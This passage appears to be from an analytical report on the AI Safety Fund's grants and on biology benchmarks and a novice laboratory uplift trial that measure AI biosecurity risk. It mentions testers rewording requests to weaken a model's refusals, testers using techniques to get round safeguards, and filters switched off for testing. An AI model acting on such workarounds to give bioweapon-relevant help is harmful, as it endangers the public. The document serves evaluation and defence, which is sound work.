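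The change of manager fits the timing best. Meridian wrote in its closure notice that a shrinking pipeline of work and the funding climate for American non-profits had caused a financial crisis. Its evaluators were presumably reviewing the proposals in the same months. The Forum made the awards 173 to 202 days after the notice. Its post of 13 June gave a contact address for the Fund at the Forum's own domain, so the Forum was already answering for the Fund during most of that time.

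It is unclear what the Forum did between June and November. An unofficial copy of the AI Safety Fund's old home page has a notice that the Forum would announce the results of "the recent grant cycle" after the handover. The copy is on an unrelated website, so it is weak evidence, and the notice does not show whether Meridian had already chosen the winners. Even if Meridian had, the Forum took about five months to turn a finished list into grants, so the handover probably delayed the grants by several months.

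The wait also affected unsuccessful applicants, because a team that applied in January 2025 had to decide whether to keep its staff free for a project that might never be funded. It is not known when the Fund told these applicants they had been rejected, or whether it passed any of their proposals to other donors, as Meridian had said it might.

### Raised, awarded and left over

In December 2025 the Forum described the Fund as having "over $10 million", and in its annual report for the same period it called the Fund a $12 million initiative. The figures are compatible. The larger one may be more exact, or it may include later contributions or interest on money that went unspent for two years.

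After $9.2 million in awards, a $12 million fund would have about $2.8 million left, but a fund barely over $10 million would have only about $0.8 million. Meridian's fees would have to come out of that remainder, and neither organisation has published them. At the average second-round grant of about $473,000, the remainder would pay for between one and five more projects, so it could not have funded many of the 90 or so proposals that the Fund rejected.

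A third figure in the annual report is hard to reconcile with the other two. In the opening letter, the executive director wrote that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million for research through its partnership with the Fund. The two rounds total at least $0.8 million less than that. He may have included the money reserved for future projects. He may also have included the Forum's share of a laboratory study that it funds with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, although the Forum presents that study separately from the Fund's benchmarks.

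First-round grants were smaller, averaging about $333,000. According to the annual report, they covered biosafety evaluations, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and the detection of deceptive behaviour by AI systems. This invited round therefore went beyond the two biology benchmarks, but those are the only first-round projects that the report presents individually. It does not name the other ten recipients, who would have shared about $3.3 million at the average grant size.

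There is no sign of a grant from the Fund in 2026. The Frontier Model Forum's list of updates up to mid-February contains one item from the new year, on sharing information about threats. In late August, the Forum still listed two rounds on the Fund's page and wrote about the remaining money in the future tense. The Forum could have made a grant without announcing it, as it did for a few weeks in November 2025. But by late August more than eight months had passed since the last announcement, a long time for money meant for "urgent bottlenecks".

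### Two British programmes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has run two grant programmes whose dates overlap with the Fund's. The table compares their first rounds with the Fund's two rounds.

| Programme | Money announced | Winners chosen | Applications | Awards | Size of award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, invited round | October 2023 | By about April 2024 | By invitation | 12 | About $333,000 on average |
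| AI Safety Fund, open round | October 2023 | By November 2025 | Over 100 | 11 | About $473,000 on average |
| Systemic Safety Grants | May 2024 | Planned for January 2025 | Over 300 | 20 | Up to £200,000 |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | By February 2026 | Over 800 | 60 | Usually £50,000 to £1 million |

The Systemic Safety Grants pay for research on protecting society and its infrastructure from the effects of AI, for example in hospitals or financial markets. The government announced the money at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reports that applications were due by 26 November, decisions by the end of January 2025 and formal awards in February. The first phase had £4 million, roughly as much as the Fund's second round, and the government had set aside £8.5 million in all.

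The UK AI Security Institute's review was elaborate for such a short schedule. According to the Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, more than 150 external reviewers cut the applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the Institute chose the final 20. Applications were due eight weeks before the Fund's first deadline. It is unclear whether the Institute's programme kept to its plan, but if it did, its winners had their awards before Meridian's evaluators had spent six weeks on the Fund's proposals.

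Part of the difference is that the British programme could use two public funding bodies that review grants all the time, while Meridian had to assemble evaluators for a new fund. The UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, also asked applicants early on for a detailed budget and the information it needed for background checks. Meridian checked early whether applicants could sign the grant agreement, which should have saved time at the end, at least until the manager changed.

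The Alignment Project, which funds research on how to make AI systems do what people intend, is larger than the Fund. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before a second review. Even with this extra stage, it chose the winners about seven months after the launch. The Fund's open round received an eighth as many applications and took about a year from the first call to the awards.

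Several of the Fund's donors also fund the Alignment Project. Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences supported it from the start, and Microsoft and OpenAI had joined by the time the Institute named the winners. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, which Business Today dates to 19 February 2026. This was more than the Fund had awarded to all 11 of its second-round grantees combined. The Alignment Project's total funding rose to £27 million, about three times the size of the AI Safety Fund, though this is the money available, not the amount awarded to the first 60 projects.

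The two funds support different work, so one can't replace the other. For example, theoretical research on making AI training more predictable does not test whether today's chatbots can help someone grow a virus. Three of the four companies that founded the AI Safety Fund have since put money into the government programme, but none has announced a further contribution to the Fund. The companies have not said why. In early 2026, the government programme had just funded 60 projects, while the Fund had lost its administrator and taken ten months to answer its applicants.

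Private funders can be even faster when grants are small. The Foresight Institute promises decisions within eight weeks of each quarterly deadline and has a budget of $1.5 million to $2 million a year, according to its *New funding category open in Foresight's AI safety grants*. The Long-Term Future Fund paid 141 grants, averaging about $38,000, in the 11 months that Zhang and colleagues cover.

The AI Safety Fund compares better with other funds on money awarded than on waiting time. It awarded about $370,000 a month between its launch and November 2025, while the Long-Term Future Fund paid out roughly $490,000 a month. The AI Safety Fund was slow, but its large grants kept its monthly average fairly high. The money came in two batches 19 months apart, so the average doesn't show how long a researcher with a good idea in the spring of 2024 would have had to wait for funding.

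### How far the models moved meanwhile

Delay matters more for tests of AI models than for most research, because the models change. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. When the companies announced the Fund, the index stood at 125.8, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4. When the Forum named the second group of grantees, it stood at 154.7, the score of GPT-5.2 Pro. That is a rise of 28.9 points, or roughly 13.6 points a year. At that rate, the models gained about 12 points while the first applicants waited for the list of winners.

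Benchmarks are the most exposed to funding delays. Their questions have to be hard enough that current models fail some of them, and questions planned in January 2025 could be too easy by the time the money arrives. In an uplift study, researchers must choose a model before they recruit participants and usually have to keep it until the end, so the result describes a model that the public may have stopped using. Work on methods, such as Apollo Research's monitors for scheming agents, should stay useful longer, though someone still has to check that the methods work on newer systems.

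The delay did less harm because it came before these projects started. A team that gets its grant in November 2025 can test the models available then, whatever it wrote in its proposal. But the Fund lost the chance to learn about models released earlier that year while people were still deciding how to use them. On the British programme's 66-day schedule, the biosecurity and cybersecurity winners would have had their decisions in late March 2025, seven to eight months earlier than they did. Model progress over that period amounts to eight or nine points on Epoch's index.

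The Fund's rule about deployed models makes the loss somewhat greater, because results arrive after a model's release even when the grant is prompt. How much the additional delay affected the second-round projects depends partly on whether the Forum let the winners update their ten-month-old plans before signing, which it has not disclosed.

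## What did the biology benchmarks measure and find?

SecureBio and Nemesys Insights each built a biology benchmark with the Fund's money. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test checks whether a model can solve practical problems in virus experiments, and the best models now outscore every virologist who has taken it. Nemesys Insights' Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark covers a bacterial attack from the first decision to its execution, and experts judge how much a model's answers would help the attacker. Its developers have reported results for one model, which gave accurate but mostly incomplete answers.

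### How SecureBio built the virology test

Laboratory experiments depend heavily on tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the bench and rarely write down. An experienced virologist can often tell from a glance at a dish of cells that something has gone wrong, and can guess the cause. SecureBio wanted to know whether models had this kind of knowledge, so it asked virologists for problems from their own experiments.

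The team recruited contributors by email and at the annual meeting of the American Society of Virology, where it talked to dozens of virologists. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts submitted more than 500 questions. SecureBio reviewed and edited these and tested them on non-experts, presumably to remove any that an outsider could answer with a search engine. The final set had 322 questions. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* gives the number of virologists as 57, perhaps because some contributors had no questions in the final set.

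Of the 322 questions, 221 include an image and 101 are text only. The images are original micrographs and photographs, so they probably did not appear in a model's training data with explanatory captions from a journal.

The test covers laboratory methods for working with viruses, which are useful for vaccine research and could also help an attacker. SecureBio left out general molecular biology, which would have made the test less specific, and overtly hazardous material.

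### How the scoring works

Each question lists several possible answers, and a model has to select all the correct ones. SecureBio can also pose the questions in an open-ended form, but the scores below are for the version with listed answers.

For example, an invented question might show a dish of cells that turned cloudy overnight and list five statements about the cause. Someone who flips a coin for each statement has a (1/2)⁵ = 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. Over 322 such questions, they would get about ten right, or 3 per cent. Guessing would score 20 per cent on an ordinary multiple-choice test with five options and one correct answer.

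Guessing rarely works under this rule, but people who know most of the material can also score low. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80 per cent of the time will get all five right only 0.8⁵ = 33 per cent of the time, if the mistakes are independent. The last column of the table reverses this calculation to estimate accuracy per statement from the published scores. It is only an illustration, because real questions need not have exactly five statements and mistakes tend to cluster.

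| Who answered | Score | Share of experts outscored | Accuracy per statement, if every question had five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipper (calculated) | 3% | – | 50% |
| Virologists with internet access | 22.1% | – | 74% |
| OpenAI's o3, 2025 | 43.8% | 94% | 85% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5, pre-release version, April 2026 | 52.0% | 100% | 88% |

The last column gives a fairer impression of the experts than their score of 22.1 per cent, which looks very low for people answering questions in their own field. Virologists who were right about three statements in four would score roughly 22 per cent. The models' lead over them is smaller than a ratio of two to one suggests, though still large.

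### What experts and models scored

The expert baseline and the o3 result come from *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a summary of the test that SecureBio published with the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The virologists could use the internet and answered questions in their own sub-areas. To work out how many o3 had beaten, the researchers compared its score with each expert's on the questions in that expert's specialty. This is better than comparing o3's average with the experts' average, because no virologist has to answer questions outside their own field.

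Model developers have since reported similar expert scores. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a paper from OpenAI, gives 22 per cent. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports an expert average of 21.1 per cent on text questions only. Images are therefore probably not the reason people find the test hard. However, Reflection AI describes a version with 279 questions, so the two averages may not be strictly comparable.

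In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5. It scored 52.0 per cent, the highest of any model SecureBio had tested, and was the second model to beat every expert, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The top model had already outscored 94 per cent of experts when the test came out a year earlier, so comparing models with experts left little room to measure progress from the start and can no longer measure further gains.

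The best model missed 48% of the questions, so raw accuracy can still separate models. How much higher a model could score depends partly on how many questions have a debatable answer key, and that number is unknown.

Two models a point apart on this test could easily rank in the opposite order on another 322 questions. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score a margin of 0.3 points, based on at least ten runs, but this measures only how much the score varies when the same model repeats the same questions. If the 322 questions are a random sample of the problems that come up in virology, the standard error is about 2.8 points.

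SecureBio had also switched off the filter that normally blocks biological content, so the score measures what the model can do, and members of the public may get less from it. GPT-5.5 refused none of the virology questions. But in about 22 hours of open conversation, three biologists found that it often discussed dangerous topics in general terms and withheld practical details. They could sometimes weaken its refusals by rewording a request.

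Refusals are a bigger problem on more sensitive tests. SecureBio has modelled two further benchmarks on the virology test, one about general laboratory methods and one about especially worrying pathogens. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 per cent of the pathogen questions and did better than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. That could mean it knew more, or only that it answered the easier questions. SecureBio largely avoided this problem in the virology test by leaving out overtly hazardous material.

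### The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark

Nemesys Insights and a partner, Frontier Design Group, started from the criticism that existing benchmarks can give a misleading total score because they are long lists of unrelated questions. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that fails 75 per cent of the questions on a test. If the 25 per cent it gets right add up to fairly complete instructions for one task, the model may be more dangerous than its score suggests.

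They also complained that existing tests concentrated on sophisticated biology, although a small group with little training is more likely to attempt an attack and has more to gain from a chatbot's help. They said the tests also neglected the parts of an attack that aren't biology, such as choosing a target or avoiding the police.

The developers therefore broke a bacterial attack down into levels. The top level has nine categories, including acquisition, production and operational security. These divide into 27 elements and then into 117 tasks. Each task has a set of questions an attacker might ask while carrying it out, such as which weapons terrorist groups have favoured in the past. The lowest level consists of prompts, the exact words a tester types into the model. Because every prompt belongs to a task, a tester can see which parts of an attack a model helps with most.

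Ten biosecurity experts commented on a draft of the categories and then listed the tasks. Seven experts and eight non-experts wrote the questions. The non-experts took part because an attacker without training might ask different questions than a microbiologist would. Each task went to at least three writers, and to five if the experts thought AI could help with it extensively.

They produced 2,991 questions. The developers removed those that were duplicates, made no sense or were easy to answer without AI. They also set aside questions about terrorism in general, such as how to communicate secretly, which would suit a broader security test. This left 1,361 questions, fewer than half.

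Turning questions into prompts took a second round of writing and filtering. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) describe collecting more than 7,000 candidate prompts from people writing them online, red-teaming exercises and existing benchmarks. They removed duplicates and low-quality prompts, then checked whether each remaining prompt could reveal uplift. This left 1,010 prompts, about one in seven of the candidates.

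Under the uplift check, the most distinctive part of the method, a prompt qualified only if ordinary search tools did not easily answer it. The information might be missing from the web, take hours to collect or require further analysis, or the search might return a wrong answer. This keeps a model from looking dangerous merely because it repeats information that is easy to find.

For this check, the developers first established that search did badly on each prompt, then counted a good answer from the model as uplift. That is a reasonable shortcut for a benchmark, but unlike an uplift study, it can't show whether anyone would succeed at the task with the model's answer.

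### What the pilot found

The developers tried the benchmark on one open model, which they did not name because it refused so few requests. A program can score most benchmarks by comparing the model's answers with a key, but here the answers are long and open-ended and there is no key, so people have to rate them. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes how 15 experts rated 942 responses. Each expert rated 200 to 400 of them, so a response got roughly three to six ratings.

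The model refused about 8.1 per cent of the prompts. An ordinary user would probably have been refused more often, because the testers used techniques for getting round the model's safeguards. The developers expected a safe model to refuse most of the prompts despite these techniques.

The table gives the main ratings on scales from 0 to 10. The paper calls the "hazard" rating "safety", but it is renamed here because a higher score means a more dangerous response. The developers set a threshold of 6 for readers who want to catch any sign of danger and 8 for those who tolerate more risk.

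| Measure | Average | Responses at 6 or above | Responses at 8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7.32 | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 4.75 | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Hazard | 3.43 | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| All three | – | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| Hazard alone, or accuracy and completeness together | – | 47.6% | 14.3% |

The model was usually right but often left out steps that an attacker would need. Its average score for completeness fell between 4 and 6. A 4 means a response covers some of the relevant steps but is unlikely to be enough to carry out the task, and a 6 means it covers most of them.

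Based on these results, the developers gave the model a B+ at the lower threshold and an A- at the higher one, and concluded that it posed a relatively low risk. The grades somewhat favour the model because each is an average of three: one for responses that were worrying on all three measures, one for responses that were worrying on either count in the last row of the table, and one for a combined risk score. The first and third gave almost identical results (10.0 and 10.1 per cent at the lower threshold), so together they outweigh the second's much less favourable 47.6 per cent.

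The pilot paper's printed formula for the combined risk score also doesn't match its reported results. The formula multiplies five times the hazard rating by half the product of accuracy and completeness. With the average ratings, this gives about 298, but the paper reports an average score of 32.81 and sets its thresholds at 55 and 70. Adding the two parts instead gives 34.5, close to the reported average, so the multiplication sign should probably be a plus sign.

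The breakdown by category has a more serious problem. For the measure in the table's last row, the overall share is 47.6 per cent, but the lowest figure for any of the nine categories is 75.9 per cent. An overall share can't be lower than the share in every category. The category figures probably count responses that were accurate but incomplete. The paper also reports 124 prompts above the lower threshold on the combined score, but 10.1 per cent of 942 is only about 95. Two headings in the grade conversion table seem to be swapped, because as printed the table would give the 47.6 per cent an F instead of its C.

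These errors matter because the developers suggest that a company could use the grades to decide whether to release a model, for example by holding it back if its grade at the lower threshold fell to a C. The company would first need corrected formulas and tables. The errors don't cast doubt on the experts' ratings.

### What came out after the hazard review

The three papers on the bacterial benchmark came out in December 2025, six months after the Frontier Model Forum reported that they were waiting for the hazard review. The developers published the outline of the first five categories but withheld the details of the last four, which cover the later stages of an attack and operational security. They also restricted the ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users because it could serve as a blueprint. In the pilot paper, they reported how many prompts drew the most worrying responses but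 did not print them.

The review left enough detail for other researchers to criticise the design. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a paper on the risks of AI agents in biology, calls the framework an important step towards realistic tests, but objects that it is organised mainly around tasks and has no explicit scale for how serious a misuse has become. For its own comparisons, the paper uses an older benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), as the most standard reference point.

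The virology test probably spread partly because it is easy to run. A company can give a new model the 322 questions and score its answers against a key the same day. The bacterial benchmark requires a panel of experts every time. Its developers say this takes far fewer resources than red-teaming, but a company that releases a new model every few months may still prefer the virology test.

### The second-round biology grants

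SecureBio's second grant is for evaluations of AI agents on tasks that could enable large-scale harm. The closest match among its publications is *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a machine-learning conference paper that presents a benchmark of three laboratory-related tasks. The benchmark should not count as a result of the grant. The paper's acknowledgements name Sentinel Bio and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and also mention unnamed organisations, which could include the AI Safety Fund. But the tasks had already appeared in reports by Anthropic and OpenAI between May and August 2025, months before the second-round awards, so the grant can't have paid for the original tasks, though it might have paid for later testing.

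The benchmark is still useful for judging the virology test because the same organisation moved from asking models questions to giving them tasks. In one task, an agent writes code for a robot that moves small amounts of liquid between containers. In another, it designs pieces of DNA that a laboratory could join together. The third task is more sensitive, and several models refused it entirely.

Every model that answered did better than the median expert. On the robot task, the experts averaged 0.20 out of 1, while the models ranged from 0.51 to a perfect score. However, only nine experts completed that task, and they had to write Python code, which is not how most biologists work. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the coding requirement may have held the experts back.

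The researchers also tested the robot task in a real laboratory, using a commercial kit and an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high. A human assistant sent the model photographs of the robot and passed on any error messages until the code ran. All three attempts produced the intended DNA. The model did better than in the simulated test, probably because the assistant kept returning its errors, whereas in the simulation it often failed to check its work. A benchmark can therefore understate what a model achieves with a person's help.

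The Frontier Model Forum's titles for the other three biology projects suggest quite different kinds of work. FutureHouse's project is about benchmarks for designing experiments, which would require a model to plan work as well as explain what went wrong. Caltech's BioSentinel appears to be a detector for proteins that imitate dangerous ones, so it would be a defence rather than a test of chatbots. Faculty AI's project is to automate part of the search for biological risks in AI models. All three could still have been under way in autumn 2026.

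### Can a question-and-answer score predict practical help?

The main objection to these benchmarks is that answering questions about biology is different from helping someone do biology. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on testing models for severe risks, points out that real attackers don't choose from a list of answers. It also notes that GPT-4 answered 60 to 75 per cent of the WMDP questions correctly, while several studies of GPT-4 and other models found that using them gave no significant advantage over using the internet alone.

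One of those studies was OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM aided biological threat creation*, from early 2024. On a ten-point accuracy scale, participants who had the model scored higher than those with only the internet, by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 points among students. Neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI added that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat.

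This evidence against the virology test is weaker than it looks. The models were much less capable than those of 2026, and a real difference may not reach significance in a small study. OpenAI also scored written answers, so it did not measure success in a laboratory either. SecureBio designed its test around practical troubleshooting, in part because textbook knowledge had proved a poor guide to what a model could help with.

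The case for taking the virology scores seriously rests on the claim that a lack of tacit laboratory skills stops many would-be attackers. Writers at AI Frontiers argue that these skills have kept the number of capable people small, because a person normally needs access to a laboratory to begin acquiring them. If a chatbot can give anyone expert troubleshooting, that barrier gets lower. Sample wording in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, likewise assumes that specialised technique is a major obstacle for novices, so a model that gives PhD-level advice on it would be a cause for concern. If the main obstacle is something else, such as getting materials or avoiding detection, a high virology score means much less.

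The virology test also differs from a novice's situation in a way that better questions can't fix. It measures only the answers to well-posed questions. A virologist wrote each question, chose the photograph and included the details that matter. A novice would have to notice that the experiment was failing, work out what to tell the model, understand the reply and carry it out with little practice at lab work.

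The teams behind the two benchmarks accept much of this. Liu and colleagues write that question-and-answer results show expert-level knowledge but not whether a model can use it in multi-step work, so they built tasks for agents. Ackerman and colleagues consider benchmarks insufficient on their own and want developers to combine them with red-teaming. They add that, as far as they know, nobody who helped design the benchmark has ever planned a biological attack, so a real attacker might think of a route they missed.

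SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 suggest that knowledge and practical skill are only loosely related. The model had the best virology score on record and did well on all three agent tasks, but didn't come first on any of them. Some of its errors on those tasks were simple, such as wrongly indented code. A company could use virology scores to judge roughly which models can do laboratory-related work, but not to rank them reliably.

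Low scores on these benchmarks are therefore more informative than high ones. A model that can't answer a virologist's question, even when the problem is perfectly described, is unlikely to rescue a beginner's experiment. The virology test could have provided this reassurance when models scored below the experts, but it can't for models that beat every expert. Assessing those models requires testing how beginners get on in a laboratory, and the Forum and Sentinel Bio have paid for a trial that does this.

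## Does AI help novices do biology in a real laboratory?

In the summer of 2025, 153 beginners spent eight weeks teaching themselves laboratory biology, half of them with AI models and half with only the internet. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the three main tasks. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks, so the models may have helped a little. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

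Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

### Who paid for the trial

In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum said that it and Sentinel Bio were funding a large laboratory study of whether AI could help non-experts do expert-level work. That study is almost certainly this trial by Hong and colleagues, who name the Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation as their funders. The Forum's description also matches the trial, including its internet-only control group and the laboratory's biosafety level.

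It is less clear whether the Forum's share came from the AI Safety Fund. The Forum listed the study separately from the two benchmarks the Fund had supported, and the paper does not mention the Fund. This suggests the Forum used its own budget. But the Forum was taking over the Fund at about that time, so the researchers might have credited the Forum for a grant that came from the Fund.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, put its cost at $1.9 million in a post for the AI testing organisation METR (2026). If the three funders paid equal shares, the Forum's was about $630,000, more than half of its total spending in the filing labelled 2024. That is a lot for the Forum's own budget, but possible if the Forum had grown, so the cost doesn't show whether the money came from the Fund. Without a clearer statement, the trial can't count as a result of the Fund.

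The Fund's open calls were very unlikely to produce a study this large. The trial cost more than three times the largest grant on offer and took four people more than a year, while the Fund limited projects to one year.

### Review before publication

The Forum had promised that an "independent advisory board" of biosafety and national security experts would review the results and decide when to release them. Hong and colleagues report that the board authorised publication, and that the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on it. The Forum's representative was presumably its executive director, Chris Meserole, who was one of the ten members. The funders also advised on the study's design but had no authority over it.

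Calling the work "independent" is therefore generous, although the funders' representatives were a small minority. The researchers also thank staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for help with design and operations. The companies probably had to cooperate to some extent, because the models ran without their usual biological safety filters.

The paper came out 180 days after the last session. A finding of little uplift is easy for AI companies to accept, so publishing it doesn't show how the board would have handled an alarming one. The Frontier Model Forum does not seem to have publicised the result. The latest item in a September 2026 copy of its news list is dated 16 February, two days before the paper appeared.

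### What the beginners had to do

Participants could have no more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques, and about four in five were undergraduates. The researchers assigned them to the two groups at random, which makes it unlikely that one group started with much more ability. Everyone then had 39 four-hour sessions.

The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and using cells to produce a harmless virus. Together they model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The study also included a warm-up task, measuring tiny amounts of liquid, and an extra task, measuring the amount of RNA in a sample.

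Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. They had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could read online forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an expert.

The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The researchers chose these companies' models partly for their scores on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, so the trial tested fairly directly what such scores mean in practice. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to a group. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

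### Four people against five

The trial's primary endpoint, the main outcome the researchers chose in advance to judge it by, was completing all three core tasks. The table shows this result and the secondary outcomes. The head counts for individual tasks were calculated from the published percentages and ratios.

| Task | AI group (77 people) | Internet group (76 people) | Ratio of success rates | P value |
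|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 63 (81.8%) | 59 (77.6%) | 1.05 | 0.329 |
| Cell culture (core) | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 12 (15.6%) | 14 (18.4%) | 0.85 | 0.752 |
| Virus production (core) | 14 (18.2%) | 9 (11.8%) | 1.54 | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 8 (10.4%) | 5 (6.6%) | 1.58 | 0.290 |

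The P value is the probability that the AI group would do at least this well compared with the internet group if the models made no difference. A result is conventionally called statistically significant if its P value is below 0.05. For the core tasks it was 0.759, so chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

The result does not prove that the models were useless. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its completion rate would have been 7.8 per cent, higher than the internet group's. It would have needed 13 completions for a statistically significant lead over the internet group's five. If AI doubled the success rate, the AI group would have had about ten completions on average, so the trial would probably have missed the effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling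 of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

The researchers had planned for many more completions. Their pilot simulations suggested success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, or about 14 people against 31. The trial rules out a gain that large in percentage points, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ends at 6.9 points in favour of AI. It can't rule out the same relative gain, which would slightly more than double the success rate, because the interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

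Success was also concentrated in a few people. At least five people in the internet group passed both the cloning task and the virus task, whereas one or two would have done so if passing one were unrelated to passing the other. The primary result therefore depended heavily on how many unusually able beginners each group happened to get.

### The pooled estimate

The researchers combined the results from all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts with rough assumptions about an effect and updates them with the data. They estimated that a beginner with AI was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62.

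Suppose 20 in 100 beginners succeed at a task using only the internet. The best estimate is that about 28 would succeed with AI, but the number could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 52, so AI could be slightly harmful or very helpful. The modelled probability that AI helps at all is 85.5 per cent.

The researchers designed this post-hoc analysis after seeing the results, because the planned analysis had too few completions to work with. Researchers who already have the data can try several analyses and favour the most interesting one, even unintentionally. Hong and colleagues partly addressed this risk by fitting four versions of the model and choosing the one that best predicted data left out of the fitting. The other versions gave similar pooled estimates. The figure of 1.42 is still better treated as a prediction for the next trial than as a finding of this one.

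### Signs of help along the way

The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture. On average, the AI group succeeded about six days earlier than the internet group, and its successful members typically needed three attempts instead of four. Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, 79.7 per cent of the AI group passed the task, compared with 62.5 per cent of the internet group, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). But the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the higher chance of a false positive that this creates. Leaving out people who dropped out can also upset the balance that random assignment created.

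The researchers also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and more of the AI group than of the other group reached 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task also counts for the first four, so an early lead can carry through the whole task. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, counts 17 steps but reports the same single exception, the last step of molecular cloning.

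The virus production result also needs some caution. The researchers lowered the pass mark after the trial, but before they knew who was in which group, because the small amounts of DNA they had supplied made the original mark unrealistic. In the AI group, 14 people passed under the new mark, but only 10 reached the task's supposedly easier milestone, which measured something else.

### Why high benchmark scores did not carry over

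OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outscored 94 per cent of the virologists who took SecureBio's test. Novices can make use of this ability in computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer-based biology tests that included SecureBio's, access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. This is about three and a half times as high. The study's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds. The one exception was a long-form virology test, where novices scored about the same with or without AI.

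*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls these two studies the most rigorous attempts yet to base assessments of AI biosecurity risk on evidence. Together, the studies show that beginners' inability to get answers out of a chatbot does not fully explain the gap between benchmark and laboratory results.

The results only partly fit the obvious explanation, a lack of hands-on skill. Cell culture requires clean technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells, which people usually learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group succeeded at it, and it was the task where AI seemed to help most. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so demonstrations may have taught some of these skills better than text.

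Molecular cloning often went wrong before the lab work began. Participants needed the models to analyse DNA sequences and recommend materials, and the models frequently got this wrong. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the right ones at about the same rate.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans give these errors more weight in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a SecureBio and RAND analysis from November 2026. They studied the participants' conversations with the models, found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and concluded that a lack of hands-on knowledge was not the only barrier. Hong and colleagues had also reported the cloning errors, but put more emphasis on what beginners don't know, such as how to recognise a bad answer.

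The errors help explain how a model could beat virologists on a test and still mislead a beginner. SecureBio had left general molecular biology out of its virology test, so a high score was not good evidence about cloning. But the researchers had also looked at a separate benchmark of cloning problems when they chose the models, and those scores did not translate into success either.

Poor use of the models probably played some part. Hong and colleagues report that 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an easy way to ask what is wrong with a dish of cells. The true share may be lower, because the count excluded uploads to Anthropic's Claude, from which the researchers could not export files. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a benefit.

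The trial's design could have biased the result in either direction. The researchers supplied the materials and simplified the cloning, which made the work easier than a real project. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and ask people for help. The trial also provides little evidence about people with some training, who can spot bad advice and may benefit from AI sooner than beginners. Righetti accepts that the trial directly covered only one threat, and wants researchers to start piloting studies of experts.

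He also acknowledges that trials may underestimate what models can do, because users and toolmakers need time to learn how to use them well. He still thinks the result should lower estimates of the risk from mid-2025 models, since most experts had expected more uplift.

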